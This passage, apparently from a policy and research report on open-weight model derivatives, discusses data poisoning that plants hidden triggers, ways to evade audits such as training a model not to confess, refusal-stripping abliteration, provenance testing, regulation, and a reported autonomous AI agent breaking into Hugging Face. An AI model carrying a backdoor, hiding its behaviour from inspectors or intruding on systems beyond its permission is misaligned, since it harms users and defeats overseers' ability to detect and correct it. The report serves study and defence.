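| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other handwritten digits as 7 (a small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

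Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model work out what the trait goes with. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together. The model can link German to the task, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where there are no number lists. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the model links the trait to the name instead. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

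$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding unrelated data ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%.

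The experiments mostly agree with the formula. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also eliminated the effect, although general instructions still had some effect in the cheating experiment. The formula doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes worked by itself, as it did with Gemma 3 4B at about 50,000 examples. The language models were small, and Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves, so it isn't clear how often this happens by accident.

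The trigger in the cheating experiment was an inoculation prompt, which trainers add to prevent misalignment. With clean data included, misalignment rose under that prompt but not under a normal one. Someone who tested the poisoned examples separately, or tested the finished model only with normal prompts, would have found almost nothing wrong.

### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector with the original model can use all of these methods, including the comparisons of activations. Having the original also weakens some of the theoretical attacks. The undetectability theorem applies to an inspector who sees only the finished network. Subtracting the original's weights would show that someone had replaced a random layer or added a signature check, though not necessarily why. But a comparison can't reveal anything the two models share, such as a backdoor already in the original. Introspection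 adapters are also worse at detecting behaviours that were already present. In two tests, they reported a behaviour in 22–26% of answers when fine-tuning had added it later, but in only 8–10% when it was already in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter.

An inspector who lacks the exact original can sometimes compare the derivative with a related model instead. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models they were built from, and their agent identified the false facts about as well as it had with the exact originals. If the model family is unknown, the inspector can still question the derivative, or train it a little on several suspected behaviours and compare how easily it learns each one. An introspection adapter is less useful in this case because it is made for one particular starting model.

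An adversary who expects an inspection can prepare for each of these methods. They can train the model not to confess, and this training made AuditBench's best tool much less useful on models trained with example conversations. They can also mix in ordinary data to weaken the traces in the average activations. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the right clean data might also strengthen a backdoor. However, they used closely matched examples while Minder and colleagues used unrelated web text, and neither group tested for both effects. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so an attacker could train a derivative until the adapter no longer reveals the change. The AuditBench models were trained to withstand questioning, which is an easier test for the adapter than an attack designed to defeat it.

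For high-stakes uses, repeating the fine-tuning on a trusted original may be safer than inspecting somebody else's derivative. This removes the risk of secretly edited weights, but not of poisoned data. Anyone who reuses the derivative's dataset needs to test the model trained on all of it, because each part of the data may look harmless by itself.

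## Tracking derivatives and assigning responsibility after release

Most methods of inspecting derivatives work best when the inspector also has the parent model, but often nobody knows for certain which model that is. The uploader can name the parent on the derivative's model card, the page that describes it on a hosting site. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that this entry is optional and that there is no mechanism to verify it. Errors can come from carelessness, re-uploading or dishonesty. A developer that finds a fault in its released model therefore can't tell who needs a warning, and if a derivative does harm, it may be unclear whose work it was.

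### Families of derivatives

Besides fine-tuned and merged models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts quantised copies as derivatives. These store the numbers less precisely to save memory.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public host. One example is Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 recorded descendants in a tree of five generations. Only 18 come directly from the base model, 5 of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. The other 128 descend from two of those fine-tunes. A fault that first appeared in either one could have spread to dozens of models, and testing the base model would not have revealed it.

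Model documentation gets thinner with each generation. About a third of all models have no model card. When a parent model and its derivative both have cards, the derivative's is about half as long on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. The map also omits unrecorded relationships. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such cards can't support the oversight of derivatives, but accepts that better cards would still need legal backing and enforcement.

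### Models stripped of refusals

Some people make derivatives specifically to remove safeguards. One popular method, known as abliteration, edits the weights to remove the internal refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues identified. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered this way in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the site carried the abliteration label or a similar one in July.

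The totals are rough because uploaders choose the labels. One stripped model may appear several times in different compressed forms, and another may have no label. The growth is still clear, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 repositories, also found that the number of such models is growing.

Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with resources like the original developer's. They note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer assessing how novices could misuse its model therefore has to consider how experts might modify it first.

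### Which models a platform should remove

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar descriptions were still available in November. The company didn't explain why it had removed one and not the others.

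People disagree about whether removing refusals is enough to break the policy. The developer of one tool that removes them told Stokel-Walker that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone. Arditi, whose research made the method possible, feels "a bit torn".

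The policy depends on what a model is designed for, and the easiest evidence of that is the uploader's description. An uploader could get around it by deleting the words about hacking and reposting the same weights. A rule based on what the model does would be harder to get around, but the platform would have to test thousands of models, and the rule would also cover models that security teams use to study attacks. Removing a model still has some value under either rule, because it takes away the easiest place to get it.

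### Finding the parent from outputs

If the card is missing or wrong, an investigator can compare how models behave. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model $g$ and a possible parent $f$ the same $T$ random prompts and measure how often they choose the same next token:

$$\mu(f,g) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

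Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the investigator also compares the suspect with control models, and identifies $f$ as the parent only if the suspect agrees with $f$ significantly more often than with any control. Suppose the suspect agrees with $f$ on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 22 prompts, so a difference of 120 is strong evidence that $f$ is the parent.

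Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. When the test identified a parent, it was right 90–95% of the time (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true relationships (recall). Using more prompts found more of the derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models with similar training.

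The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another that included specialised medical and coding models. Heavy retraining can also hide a relationship between models, and the test assumes that nobody is deliberately disguising the model.

Precision would also be lower if few of the uploads searched were derived from the model in question. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads derive from a model with a dangerous fault. A test that finds 85 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 85 correct matches and 99 false ones. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to warn, but not for accusing anyone of breaking a licence.

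### Finding relatives from weights

An investigator with both sets of weights could measure how similar they are. This works on ordinary derivatives, but it is easy to defeat because the order of the neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the model's answers.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying the layer's two matrices together. If $v_k$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $k$ and $u_k$ its outgoing weights, then

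$$M = W_2 W_1 = \sum_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Shuffling the neurons only changes the order of the sum. Doubling $v_k$ and halving $u_k$, another way to disguise a layer, leaves each product as it was. Part of $M$ looks alike in all trained models of this type, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $I$ is the identity matrix. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' remainders $R$, layer by layer. They compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same shape:

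| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuned | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fine-tuned | 0.995 |
| Code Llama 7B | Trained much further | 0.336 |
| Seven other models | Independent | Below 0.001 |

Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons of derivatives from four model families. This removed over 93% of the signal from a direct comparison of weights but didn't change the score they devised.

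But the method works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR 10.7B, whose makers built it from Mistral 7B's weights by expanding the model from 32 layers to 48. An attacker can also alter the weights to lower the score. In a test on a small network, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%.

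The method also can't detect a copy made by distillation, because the copy starts from fresh weights. Distilled students had learned to imitate their teachers but scored 0.002 on average, no higher than unrelated models.

### Which came first

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. Ogawa and colleagues work out the direction from the fact that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, an improvement that its descendants mostly keep. They need only the probabilities a model gives to chosen texts. If $S_m$ is model $m$'s average log-probability per token on examples of a task $\tau$, the change from $f$ to $m$ is

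$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = S_m(\tau) - S_f(\tau)$$

Between a parent and its child, only the child's own task should improve. Here is an invented family in which somebody trained A on translation and then trained B from A on summarising:

| Comparison | Change on translation | Change on summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Base to A | +0.5 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | +0.6 |
| Base to B | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.6 |

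B has two improvements over the base, so there must be a model between them. The change from B to A is negative, so A didn't come from B.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of models, most with seven models each. When they had the training examples, they identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a seven-model tree. Their method also requires the investigator to have every model in the tree and know every task anyone trained them on, which would be unusual for models uploaded by strangers. It doesn't cover merged models, which have more than one parent.

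Developers could mark their models before release so that investigators can recognise derivatives. However, Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning, quantising and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. None of the technical reports they checked for popular open models mentioned any provenance measure. Comparing every pair of models on a platform would take a lot of computing, since 1.86 million models form about 1.7 trillion pairs, but an investigator could avoid most of this work by comparing each upload only with well-known base models.

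### The EU rule on modifiers

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and, if it poses systemic risk, to test it for dangers and report serious incidents. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rule, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

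The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn this into a number. A modifier becomes a provider if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission calls the figure indicative. The duties themselves are law. They began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

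The compute for fine-tuning all of a model's weights grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a modifier would need about a third as many tokens as the original training to reach the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so the threshold would be about 183 billion. Their longest attack to restore the filtered-out biology knowledge used 300 million, roughly 600 times fewer than that. Qi and colleagues undid most of a model's refusals in six training steps, and a few thousand examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment. Abliteration and merging need hardly any training. Almost none of the 6,500 stripped models would reach the threshold.

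The computing threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, but it has practical advantages. Modifiers can calculate before starting whether they will cross it, and it spares clinics and hobbyists who couldn't meet a model provider's duties. Other rules may still apply to a clinic because of how it uses the model. But the Act refers to significant change, and regulators could add a second trigger that better matches that wording, such as deliberately removing safeguards or publishing a model that fails a standard safety test its parent passed.

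### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses and require everyone who passes the model on to keep the same terms. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across about 320,000 parent–child model pairs and found that the two licences differed in 15% of them (roughly 48,000). Most changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people who share derivatives to include a copy of it. Yet when derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of the Gemma licence.

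Some of these uploaders may have had permission, and others may have picked a familiar licence from the menu. Even the original developer's terms can be confusing. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, but the official page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence.

Licence terms are hard to enforce even when they are clear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Licences probably have most effect on established companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and least on anonymous uploaders.

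### The American debate

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. According to Özcan and colleagues, President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, leaving voluntary guidance. In mid-2025, a White House adviser's statement suggested growing support for American leadership in open-weight models. A year later, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the US was considering a ban on open-weight AI.

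If a ban covered only Chinese models, the government would have to recognise a Chinese model after an American company had fine-tuned and renamed it. A test of outputs with the recall Nikolić and colleagues measured would miss one or two derivatives in ten, even if nobody tried to hide them. A ban based on origin also wouldn't make fine-tuning more predictable, since American models have the same problem.

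*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would move the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, rather than to centrifuges, and proposes regulating computing hardware instead of weights. That could work for training large models but seems much less suited to fine-tuning, since some of the attacks described above cost about $50 on a single chip.

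### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, is meant for developers. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even after someone strips or misuses the model | Release the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages or to approved users |
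| Red | The model crosses a line set for its field, such as cyberattacks | Suspend the release |

The green zone has the right test, because it covers modified versions as well as the original. However, the framework sets no numerical thresholds between zones. Developers make an overall judgement based on the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings where it will run and society's ability to cope, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. If a released model later turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall the weights, and the framework can only leave the response to hosting sites and others.

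Tse and colleagues present the delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, though Z.ai was in effect assessing its own conduct. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, and within about six weeks Hugging Face was removing the version advertised for use in attacks.

### Who should answer for a derivative

The framework leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because, as Casper and colleagues explain, an open model often passes through several rounds of modification in different countries, and any of the people involved could have introduced the harmful behaviour.

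*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors should bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms, in line with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. This would give companies a reason to test what they sell. It would do little about models stripped of their safeguards that people give away, and the directive itself exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

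Responsibility then depends largely on what counts as foreseeable. Nobody could have been expected to predict that training a model to be cooperative would make it more willing to help with revenge. But researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a company that sells a fine-tuned model without checking its refusals has missed a foreseeable kind of failure, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular answer that caused harm.

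The original developer could reasonably be held responsible for faults already in its weights and for failing to warn about common side effects of fine-tuning. The person who modified the model has the new data and is better placed than the developer to test the result. Neither can control an anonymous third person who then removes the model's safeguards, so making the original developer liable for every later version would in practice ban open release.

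### What openness provides

A ban on open weights would seriously hinder research. Researchers outside the developer need weights to study what happens inside a model, and much of what scientists know about superposition, refusal and hidden changes comes from open models. Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's experiments and check a developer's claims.

Defenders sometimes need open models too. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network and carried out tens of thousands of actions. Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial interfaces, but failed. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that a commercial model had refused and that the company turned to GLM-5.2, which it could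 run itself. According to Udinmwen, the intruder was a rogue agent running OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tse and colleagues add that open weights help people adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect. But Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents and tend to move towards English. That average is a poor measure of the value of a good model to a community that would otherwise have none, but it does show that releasing the weights is not enough to produce one.

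Open release also spreads power, because universities, small countries and new companies can build on a model without paying for pretraining. Organisations with money still have an advantage with the largest models. The German news site KIberblick, in its article *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum memory for running that model at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer has. But many more organisations can afford that much memory than can train such a model.

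### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Some supporters of openness argue that closed models share much of the problem, because their developers let customers fine-tune them. The evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and Betley and colleagues first saw emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which is also closed. Customers can also disguise harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting it as an unsolved problem.

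The operator of a closed service can still track and monitor fine-tuned models in ways that the developer of an open model can't. It has a record of each model's parent, training data and owner, so it doesn't need a provenance test. If it discovers a fault in a base model, it can find every derivative on its servers, test them all for the same fault and warn the customers or switch the models off. It can also watch how people use a derivative and catch side effects that tests before release missed.

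These powers help only if the operator uses them well, which customers can't check. Customers may also lose a model they depend on if the operator withdraws it. The operator controls only the models on its own servers. If a customer trains a separate model on a closed model's answers, the operator can't withdraw that new model, and Thakur and Khoury's tests of distilled models suggest that its weights wouldn't show where it came from.
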